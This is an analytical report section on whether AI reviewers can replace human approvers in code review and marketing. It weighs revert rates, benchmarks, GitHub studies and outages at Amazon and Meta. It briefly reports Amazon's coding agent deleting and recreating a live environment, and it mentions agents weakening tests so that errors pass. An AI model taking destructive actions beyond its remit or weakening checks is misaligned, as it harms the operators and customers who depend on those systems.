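These rates compare code by who wrote it. Intercom treats them as evidence for its automated approvals, but its other figures make that doubtful. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and AI approves 19%, then AI approved at most about one in five of the agent-driven ones. If the shares were similar in the period behind the revert rates, the low rates in the left-hand column mostly reflect code that a model wrote and a person approved. Human authors may also have kept the harder jobs.

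Intercom has less direct evidence about approval. In a pilot of more than 100 pull requests, it reverted none of those that AI approved, and three-quarters of approvals arrived within a sixteenth to a sixth of the earlier time. The speed gain is large enough to be convincing, but the lack of reverts is weak evidence. At the 0.53% revert rate for AI-written backend code, 100 changes would produce no reverts 59% of the time, whoever approved them. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, Claude wrote and the AI system approved another 497 pull requests, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them.

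### How easy changes flatter the model

Companies that let models approve code usually give them the safest changes and leave the rest to people. This can make a model look like a much better reviewer than people even when it catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month. Of these, 600 are easy, and 2% of them contain an error before review. The other 400 are hard, and 20% of them contain an error. People catch half of the errors in each group, while the model catches a quarter. Errors caught in review are fixed before the merge, and every missed error leads to a revert.

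| | Changes | With an error | Caught | Reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, approved by the model | 600 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Hard, approved by people | 400 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10% |

The company's dashboard shows that changes the model approved are reverted less than a sixth as often as those people approved, although the model catches half as large a share of the errors. If people had handled the easy changes instead of the model, they would have let through 6 errors rather than 9, for a revert rate of 1%. The company's total has risen from 46 reverts a month to 49.

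The company might still be right to make the switch. Three extra reverts could be worth accepting to free reviewers from 600 changes a month, especially if they spent the time on the 400 hard ones and caught more errors there. But the company can't work out the number of extra reverts by comparing 1.5% with 10%.

### Meta's risk filter

Meta has the largest deployment among these companies. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and had production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

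Meta filters changes before they can merge this way. Fixed rules exclude open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law. A machine-learning model gives each change a risk score. Only the safest 5% of human-written changes normally qualify. For automated tasks with a strong safety record, such as deleting unused code, the safest 50% can qualify if the task has gone 60 days without an incident. A language model then reads most of the remaining changes. To pass this check, every edit in a change must fit a category that Meta considers safe, and the model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10.

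The risk score alone could produce a wide gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate in the flagged group is then 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times the average, while in the other 90% it is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 times the average. The two rates differ by a factor of 13.5 before RADAR's language model reviews any code. RADAR selects its changes more strictly than this and applies other filters, which makes a factor of 50 less surprising. Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents, which may also be why the gap in incidents is so much wider than the gap in reverts.

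The rates are also hard to interpret because Adams and colleagues calculate them over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge itself. People may have approved some of those, and others may never have been merged, in which case nobody could revert them.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem, writing that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate. More informatively, they report that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Separate rates for the newly eligible changes would have been a better test, since a pooled average can hide a problem among the riskiest changes. A footnote adds that experts examined the incidents by hand and that none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a person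 would have missed them too, dropping the human check added no incidents. But the wording is ambiguous, and the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the experts' method.

RADAR also lets people step in at some points. After it approves a change from an automated source, a person can still reject the change during a delay. Some changes written by people merge at once and get a human review afterwards. Review after the merge won't stop an error from reaching production, but it can limit how long the error stays there, and the reviewer still learns what changed.

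Meta's median review time was 35% lower with RADAR. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's figures avoid some of the selection problem because its reviewer reads every pull request in the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

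The response rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may accept a mistaken comment to get it out of the way or ignore a correct one when a deadline is close. Authors also often use Codex to make the change, so the response to a model's comment sometimes comes from a model. None of these figures measures recall. The reviewer left no comments on 64% of the Codex-written pull requests, and the response rates can't show how many of those contained a bug.

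To study recall, Trębacz and colleagues tested how well the current reviewer could find problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much computation it could use. The current reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as it was given less computation. This matters for a company that plans to save money by giving low-risk changes a quick, cheap review, because models will probably write much of that code. True recall is likely to be lower for both kinds of code, since the test includes only problems that had already been found.

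Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so a shared blind spot would explain the difference. The bugs in Codex-written code might also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code so far, but they rely on indirect evidence such as the response rates. They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix later, but give no figure.

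By September 2026, an AI security scan could block merges at OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer* that every pull request goes through the scan and that the system automatically blocks any change it flags. 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* reports the interview in Chinese, and Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) summarises an English article with the same claim. Sottiaux called the models superhuman at reviewing code for correctness and security, but neither account gives a miss rate. He expects people to spend their time discussing what a change is for, preferably before anyone writes it.

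A company needs much less evidence to let a model block changes than to let it approve them. If a blocking model misses a flaw, the change still goes to the people and tests that would have checked it anyway. If it raises a false alarm, the company loses some time. When an approving model misses a flaw, the result is more serious because the model has replaced the person who might have caught it.

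### The missing comparison

Anthropic, Intercom and Meta can all undo a bad change quickly, and Anthropic and Meta also describe extensive automated testing. Adams and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results if their tests are less reliable or their releases less gradual. A company that adopts AI approval without similar testing and quick rollback has no good reason to expect the same revert rates.

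Most of these companies also have a commercial interest in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI code review, and Intercom sells its own AI products. Anthropic repeats the Claude Code team's revert figures in the launch post for Claude Ship, which also offers eligible customers at least $10,000 in credits. Clinton cites Intercom's figures to support Anthropic's approach, and Intercom was using Claude to write its code. A buyer who sees the same few figures in several places may overestimate the evidence. Meta's paper doesn't advertise a product, but the people who evaluated RADAR work for Meta, which built it.

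None of the four has published a randomised comparison. A company could run one by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for AI approval to a person instead, then counting the reverts and incidents in each half over the following weeks. In the example with 1,000 changes a month, this would compare the model's 1.5% with the 1% expected from people on the same kind of work. The company would need about 7,700 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Meta's system has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within days. At the rate of Intercom's first four weeks, the same trial would take more than two years. A company of that size would learn more quickly by planting known errors in some of its changes.

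## Code review: what independent studies and incidents show

Outside researchers can't see who approved which change inside Anthropic or Meta, so most study public projects on GitHub, where anyone can download the pull requests, the comments and the later history of the code. They can measure how often people comment on agent-written changes, how developers respond to an AI reviewer's suggestions, and how often merged changes need repair. None of these studies compares similar changes with and without a human approver, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI approval.

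### How often a person looks

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had comments only from AI agents, so roughly 84% had no recorded human review.

Maintainers may have read some of those changes and merged them without comment, which leaves the same record as merging them unread. The count can also overstate human review, because it includes comments that only say "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me).

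The 84% is also weak evidence of how people treat agents' work in particular. In projects with both human and agent authors, 69.9% of agent-written pull requests and 69.2% of human-written ones had no recorded human review. But about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

The 84% is much higher than the roughly 14% that Agarwal and colleagues reported for early 2026, partly because Duma and colleagues used a collection of pull requests assembled in 2025. The two teams also averaged differently. Suppose one project merges 900 agent-written changes without review, and nine others merge 10 each, all reviewed. Duma and colleagues pooled the changes, which in this example gives 91% unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a rate for each project before combining them,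 which gives an average of 10%. The second method is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a typical team does, while the first gives a better idea of how much unreviewed code exists.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of changes merged without review depends on the kind of change. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. The researchers suggest that teams choose what to review by perceived risk. If so, their treatment of tests is worrying, because a test that an agent has weakened can let errors through in every later change.

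AI reviews of agent-written code usually come from the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched 2.83 million agent-written pull requests for signs of an AI review and found them on 8.8%. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, sometimes alongside another. Different products can also run on the same underlying model, so a review by another product may still miss the same errors. The researchers did not look for human reviews, so their data don't show how often the AI review was the only one.

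### What comments and merge rates show

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code were attempts to understand the change. One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A question like this can reveal that the code's author misunderstood the task, a problem that a checker looking only for defects is likely to miss.

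Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. To find out why, the researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. About 29% were wrong, and for another 24% the developer fixed the problem another way. The sample excludes suggestions that developers ignored without replying. There may have been many of these, since at least 85% of the conversations AI reviewers started ended with the first comment. It is also easier to ignore a bot than a colleague, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the quality of the suggestions.

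Like the response rates that OpenAI reports, adoption rates don't measure recall. The study also offers little evidence on AI approval of AI work, because only 928 of its conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

A later study by the same team, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), followed projects over a longer period, starting before any AI reviewer took part. It analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Decisions became faster after review agents arrived in two of the three groups of projects. In the group that adopted agents rapidly, the time from opening a pull request to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines of code. Decision times did not change significantly in the third group, which had relied heavily on earlier,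 simpler AI reviewers.

According to the abstract, these gains did not bring better review quality. The study measured quality by "review smells", which are warning signs in the process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes over two days. It did not count bugs. Reviews by people alone had at least one smell 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 78% to 94% for most kinds of review that involved AI. Most of the difference came from a single smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. Any project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will have this smell. Relying on one reviewer is a risk if its errors are correlated, but the measure doesn't show whether any errors escaped. The study also counts a change as reviewed when only a model has reviewed it, so replacing every person with a model would not trigger the "lack of review"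 smell.

In the faster kinds of review, the agent usually posted a summary first and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A company would probably record that comment as a human sign-off.

Merge rates are harder still to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of 281 pull requests on which only review bots had commented, and 68.4% of 1,176 on which only people had. It concludes that review agents cannot effectively replace people. But a good reviewer who receives bad changes should lower the merge rate, so a low rate might reflect careful checking. People may also comment mainly on changes they already want and leave the rest to the bots. None of the bots in this data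 had approved or blocked anything. Some were security scanners rather than language models, including the one that appeared most often on the abandoned changes.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for much of the abandonment. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments dealt with a serious problem, based on a list of keywords. They did not do the same count for merged pull requests, so those might have been just as noisy.

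### Repairs after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closer to measuring escaped errors. It followed merged pull requests in popular projects for 30 days and looked for later changes that repaired them. A later change had to be labelled as a fix and edit at least one of the same files. A model then judged whether it repaired the earlier change. In a sample that a researcher checked by hand, 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine.

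Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent-written changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones, a difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merges. When changes were compared only within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written ones, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. At Intercom, by contrast, AI-written code was reverted far less often than human-written code.

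The changes date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the agents that wrote them are several generations old. Agents and people in the same project may also have been given different kinds of work. More importantly for a company considering AI approval, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. If agents still write somewhat more faulty code than people do, that strengthens the case for checking it well, but it doesn't show whether a person should do the checking.

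Within the same project, and with the number of files held constant, a change that took ten times as many commits (saved steps) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A company could use commit counts to help sort its changes, since those that agents struggled to finish may deserve a human reviewer even when the final version looks small and tidy.

The study also found that the same agent opened 70% of the fixes to its own changes. These fixes repaired the faults, but if a model also approves them, there may be no person who knows that the first version was wrong.

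### Errors that leave no record

Suppose an agent changes how a shop rounds tax, and every invoice comes out one cent too low. If no reviewer comments on the change and it is merged, a study of review comments will record no problem, and a study of merge rates will count it as a success. A study of reverts or fixes will find the error only if somebody notices the missing cents, traces them to that change and repairs the same file before the study period ends. For this reason, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

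People who have read a change are probably better at recognising a fault in it later, so the undercount is likely to be larger under AI approval than under human review. That would bias any comparison of their error rates. Suppose 20 errors a month escape under human review, and the team finds and fixes 10 of them with help from reviewers who remember the code. After the switch to AI approval, 40 errors escape, but the team finds and fixes only 8. The dashboard shows 20% fewer fixes, which looks like an improvement, although twice as many errors are reaching customers.

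### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from confirmed faults. A model reviews the code from before the repair, and the researchers check whether it found the fault. Several teams published such tests in 2026, and their results differ widely because the teams asked reviewers to find different things.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced c-CRAB, converted 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests. A coding agent revised the code according to the AI review, and the review succeeded if the revised code passed the test. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known defects to the pull requests that introduced them and counted how many the AI reviews identified. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 1,000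 bugs from 98 public projects, but counted only the five comments that the AI reviewer ranked as most severe. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to audit whole codebases and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

| Test | Date | Reviewer | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | March 2026 | Claude Code | 32.1% |
| | | Devin | 24.8% |
| | | PR-Agent | 23.1% |
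| | | Codex | 20.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.7% |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |
| *PROBE* | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 21.2% |
| Pereira and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% |
| | | GPT-5.2 | 33.0% |
| | | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

Claude Opus 5 has two results, 71.9% on single changes and 21.2% on whole codebases. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that lets a model approve pull requests, because testing on single changes is closer to reviewing a pull request.

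c-CRAB mainly measures how often an AI reviewer raises the same concerns as a person. That is relevant to what a company loses when it replaces human reviewers, but the scores understate how well the AI reviewers detect bugs. In one case, a person had objected that a database field was too short for its text and asked for a different field type. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a longer limit, so it failed. Human reviewers score 100% by construction, since the tests come from their own comments. Two of the researchers read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% useful.

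Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not control merges. The paper's date is misleading, because none of the models they name was among the strongest available by November 2026. Their simplest set-up also gave the model only the edited lines, and many bugs are hard to recognise without the surrounding code. Their finding about Gemini Code Assist is still informative. They rated 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team could be happy with such a reviewer for months without learning how many defects it missed.

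The benchmark *SWR-Bench* uses 1,000 manually verified pull requests with access to the full codebase. It dates from September 2025, so its original scores are a poor guide to current reviewers.

Newer models do not always find more problems. On a benchmark called AACR-Bench, *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a recall of 13% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, compared with 23% to 29% with either the older Opus 4.6 or another company's Qwen3.7-Max. Opus 4.8 made fewer false claims, with a precision of 16% against 7% to 8% for the other two models. The upgrade would therefore suit a company that uses the model for advice better than one that uses it for approval.

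### What a company would lose by dropping the reviewer

The study by Yang and colleagues comes closest to measuring what is lost, because human reviewers caught half of its bugs before the merge and people discovered the other half only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If it had replaced the reviewers, it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught, though it would also have found most of the bugs that got past them.

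Whether that is a good trade depends on how many bugs the reviewers were catching. If they caught a share *h* of all bugs, the model alone would catch

0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)

The table gives the result for three kinds of reviewer. The last column is based on the assumption that the person keeps catching the same bugs after the model is introduced.

| Bugs the person catches | Model alone | Model and person |
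|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 75% | 76% | 91% |

On these figures, the model alone catches more bugs than the person alone unless the person catches more than about 76%. But removing a careful reviewer who works alongside the model can let many more bugs through. If the reviewer catches 75% of bugs, the share missed rises from 9% to 24%. If the reviewer catches 25%, it rises from 27% to 32%, and the company might reasonably decide that the reviewer's time is more useful elsewhere.

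These calculations probably overstate the model's performance. All the bugs come from public code, some of which the models may have seen in training. When Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from a large company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The test also doesn't count false alarms, and it includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out any that neither people nor models can recognise.

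The last column may overstate what the person contributes. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected their attention, so a person working with a model may not catch the same bugs they would have caught alone.

Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs caused by another part of the code. Some reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions and comments from the code's author as accurate. Telling the model to explore the codebase more thoroughly improved its results by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, so a company should probably try better instructions before paying for more agents.

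### From finding a bug to refusing approval

A reviewer can find a bug and still approve the change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested the approval decision using three models that were current in November 2026. Each model had to accept or reject 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests.

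| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even at the high effort setting, which makes the model do more work before it answers, the best model accepted nearly half of the wrong changes. False alarms were rare, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes (about 9%) across all settings.

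Such a gate still helps. By the researchers' count, about 17% of the agent-written Django changes that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. If a model accepts 45% of the wrong changes and rejects 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of the changes it approves are wrong. The company would have cut its share of wrong changes by about half, provided that the changes it keeps are as hard to judge as these.

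There are good reasons to think the models did better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Without those 32, Shen and colleagues can no longer show that high effort reduces mistakes. The Opus reviews also averaged only about nine cents each, compared with $15 to $25 for Anthropic's commercial reviewer. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review gate of this kind, so they seem to have little reason to make one look bad. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have rejected more of the 55 changes.

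### Amazon's outages

Outages, unlike silent errors, are obvious to everyone, and they have shaped the debate about AI-written code more than any benchmark has. Amazon's are among the best known. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had, and that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in part of China.

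According to the newspaper, the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although they normally would have, so no reviewer, human or AI, passed it. A careful colleague would very likely have stopped a proposal to delete a live environment. A competent checking model might have stopped it too, since Anthropic's classifier is designed to block this kind of action. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

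In March the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers together after a series of outages, including one on its shopping site, and that an internal note had mentioned AI-assisted changes. The newspaper said junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off on such changes. Amazon disputed the account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

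If Amazon's account is right, a senior sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was out of date. Experienced staff are more likely to know such things, which supports the rule. A checking model that consulted the same wiki would probably have approved the advice. But requiring senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change soon means requiring it on nearly every change, and the senior engineers would then have the same overfull queue that leads people to approve changes without reading them.

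### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

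AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. Organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had discovered, and the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to that work. Patching is routine maintenance that can bring down a system whether a person or a model approves it. The public accounts don't show who approved the patches or what they checked, so outsiders can't judge whether a more careful reviewer would have prevented the outage.

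A company that switches from human to AI approval will still have outages, as it did before. If it normally has four a year from ordinary changes, at random times, the chance of at least one in the first month after the switch is about 28%, even if the new approver is exactly as good as the old one. The company could learn very little from an outage in that month until someone had traced the cause and established whether the previous reviewer would have caught it.

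## Marketing: approving copy, claims and advertisements

A company can't take back an advertisement that people have already read and acted on, whereas a software team can revert a bad change. Marketing teams also have fewer automatic tests than software teams do. A program can check whether a page loads and whether its price matches a list, but not whether a capsule helps people sleep.

### From the brief to the published advertisement

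Suppose a company wants to promote a magnesium capsule. A marketing manager writes a brief that covers the product, the audience and the countries. A writing model produces 12 versions of the advertisement and translates each into five languages, which makes 60 items. A checking model compares every item with the brand rules, the product claims the company has approved and the disclosures each country requires. If it finds no problem, the publishing system sends the items to websites and social networks. Over the next few weeks, the system moves spending towards the versions that get the most clicks.

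Several people might once have signed off on marketing copy before publication. The table lists typical roles and what a model would have to read to do each job.

| Decision | Person who might have signed | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and images suit the brand | Brand manager | Brand guide, earlier rejected drafts |
| Evidence supports each claim | Medical or scientific reviewer | Full studies, product dose, intended audience |
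| Disclosures are complete | Lawyer | Rules for each market, finished layout, payments to endorsers |
| The company may use the images and quotations | Lawyer or brand manager | Licences and consent records |
| The advertisement suits the local market | Country manager | Local usage and recent local news |
| The price and terms are right | Pricing manager | Current price list, approved terms of the offer |

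Moving money towards popular versions can magnify a checking error. If one of the 12 versions overstates what the capsule does, it might get a twelfth of the views at first. But a stronger claim may well attract more clicks, and if the system then gives that version half the budget, half the audience sees the false claim. A company that counts only the share of faulty versions would record 8% both before and after the budget changed.

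### A supplement advertisement that passes the brand check

The company has approved one claim for the capsule, that magnesium contributes to normal muscle function. One version of the advertisement goes further: "Clinically shown to help you fall asleep 20 minutes faster." It passes the brand check because the tone is right, the logo is in the right place and the standard health disclaimer appears at the bottom.

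The advertisement is aimed at students, but the company has no evidence that its 100 mg capsule helps them fall asleep. The study in the campaign folder reports a 20-minute improvement in people over 65 with insomnia who took 400 mg a day for eight weeks.

A checking model that reads only the study's abstract may rate the false claim as more likely to be true, because the number in the claim matches the abstract. To catch the error, it needs the full study, the product label and the campaign settings, with instructions to compare the study's dose with the label's and the study's participants with the campaign's audience. It should also search for other trials, because a marketing team is likely to have saved the study that helped its case and left out any that found no effect.

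Even with all this material, a model may miss the error, as the test on astrophysics papers showed. The company could instead let the writing model vary everything except the claim. A simple program would pass the approved sentence and send any other health claim to a scientific reviewer. The images would also need checking, because a photograph of a sleeping student beside the approved sentence about muscles would suggest that the capsule helps people sleep.

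Drug companies usually have medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material together. Much of their work is tedious checking, such as confirming that every number matches its reference and that the safety information is present, and a model could do much of it before they meet. It is harder to judge whether a study supports the impression a doctor or patient will take from the whole page. A company that tests a model only on matching numbers to references will learn little about whether it can replace the medical reviewer.

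### Disclosures, rights, local offence and prices

A required disclosure can be missing because the checker lacks the information that shows one is needed. Suppose a fitness instructor recommends the capsule in a video and doesn't mention that the company paid her $5,000. The video looks like an ordinary recommendation, and only the payment records show otherwise. A disclosure can also be in the text file but hidden from customers, for example when a phone cuts off the end of a long caption. The checker therefore needs to review the advertisement as customers will see it, on each kind of screen.

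Rights are easier to check when someone has recorded them. heise online's *Adobe Experience Manager* describes Adobe's "Governance Agent", which monitors when usage rights expire, checks compliance with brand guidelines and adjusts access rights automatically. A model should reliably catch a licence that ended on 30 June, but it will miss a customer's withdrawal of permission for her photograph if the only record is her email to a salesperson. A company can reduce this risk by having its publishing system block any photograph or testimonial without a current consent record, but somebody still has to update the record when the email arrives.

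Whether an advertisement causes offence often depends on outside events. A travel company might schedule the slogan "Disappear this weekend" for a coastal region where a ferry sinks the night before. The translation is correct and the offer is real, so the AI checker has nothing to flag unless it has been instructed to read the local news. A country manager would probably pull the campaign that morning. The company needs someone in each market who knows what is running and has the power to stop it, though that person doesn't have to approve all 60 items.

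A believable pricing mistake can cost more than an absurd one. If a hotel advertises a room for $3, the checker and the customers will probably notice. If it advertises four nights for the price of two when it meant the price of three, the offer looks generous but normal. Whether customers can insist on the mistaken price depends on the country, the terms of sale and how obvious the mistake was, but a company may honour it anyway to protect its reputation. If 600 people book at $150 a night and the hotel honours the offer, the extra free night costs it $90,000. A fixed rule that compares every offer with the approved terms would catch this mistake, but it would miss a mistake in the approved terms themselves, which can appear in every country at once.

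### What Adobe reports

According to Anthropic, Adobe uses agents in a loop to build and verify pricing and promotional pages on Adobe.com for more than 90 countries and 30 languages. The agents run in auto mode, and Adobe's engineers then receive finished pull requests to review.

This arrangement automates the permission prompts, but a person still signs off on the page. Its weak point may be the choice of reviewer, since an engineer can see whether a page is built correctly but may not read Portuguese or know what the sales team in Brazil promised its customers. Reviewers may also have more pages to check. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and the same increase at Adobe would give its reviewers about a quarter more to read. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives no error rate for Adobe's pages before or after the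 change, so its account shows that a large company works this way but not how many wrong prices it publishes.

Adobe also sells tools for running marketing with agents. eCommerceNews New Zealand describes a system in which agents produce content, run campaigns and adjust them, while people set the objectives and supervise at key decision points. According to Marketing Dive, one component, Brand Intelligence, learns a company's brand rules from review feedback, rejected material and reviewers' annotations.

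That is a sensible way to capture preferences missing from the brand guide, but it makes the checker dependent on the human review it might replace. If brand managers stop reviewing items, the system gets no new examples and may keep enforcing an old style after the brand changes it. It can also learn only from what reviewers noticed. If they rejected hundreds of drafts for the wrong shade of blue and none for unsupported health claims, the model would learn much more about judging color than about judging health claims.

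### Meta's checks on other people's advertisements

Advertising platforms automate approval on a far larger scale than any single brand. Unlike a company checking its own copy, they review advertisements from outsiders, some of them criminals who study the checks and try to get around them. The platforms also earn money from the advertisements they approve.

Reuters used internal documents to report on Meta's system in November and December 2025, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Its systems had flagged much of this activity as suspicious, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems calculated at least a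 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices to make their advertisements less profitable and less common.

Suppose Meta's estimates are accurate and 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. With a 95% threshold, Meta bans none of them, and about 900 fraudsters keep advertising. Banning all 1,000 would also remove about 100 honest businesses. If a ban were the only option, the 95% threshold would make sense only if losing an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). That is hard to justify if the victims' losses count in full, but Meta loses revenue from a ban while the victims bear the losses from fraud. A company checking its own copy can use a much lower threshold, because holding an advertisement for an hour does far less harm than banning a customer.

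Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", said it had counted many legitimate advertisements, and declined to give a newer figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The number of removals doesn't show what share of scam advertising Meta caught. It also can't be subtracted from the 15 billion, because that figure counts each time a user saw a scam advertisement, and one advertisement can be seen millions of times.

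Some of the failures came mostly from the rules, not from how well the models detected fraud. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. Meta said the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand. A perfect checker following the same rules would have passed about 112 of the 146.

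Human review could even prolong the harm. Meta normally took down advertisements that its automated systems flagged. But it left up those bought through its leading Chinese agencies until an employee had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. A company that refers doubtful items to a person should keep them unpublished until that person decides, because otherwise the review does nothing to protect the first customers who see them.

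Commercial limits also mattered. Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's China revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. The fall and rebound suggest that Meta could catch considerably more banned advertisements than it usually did.

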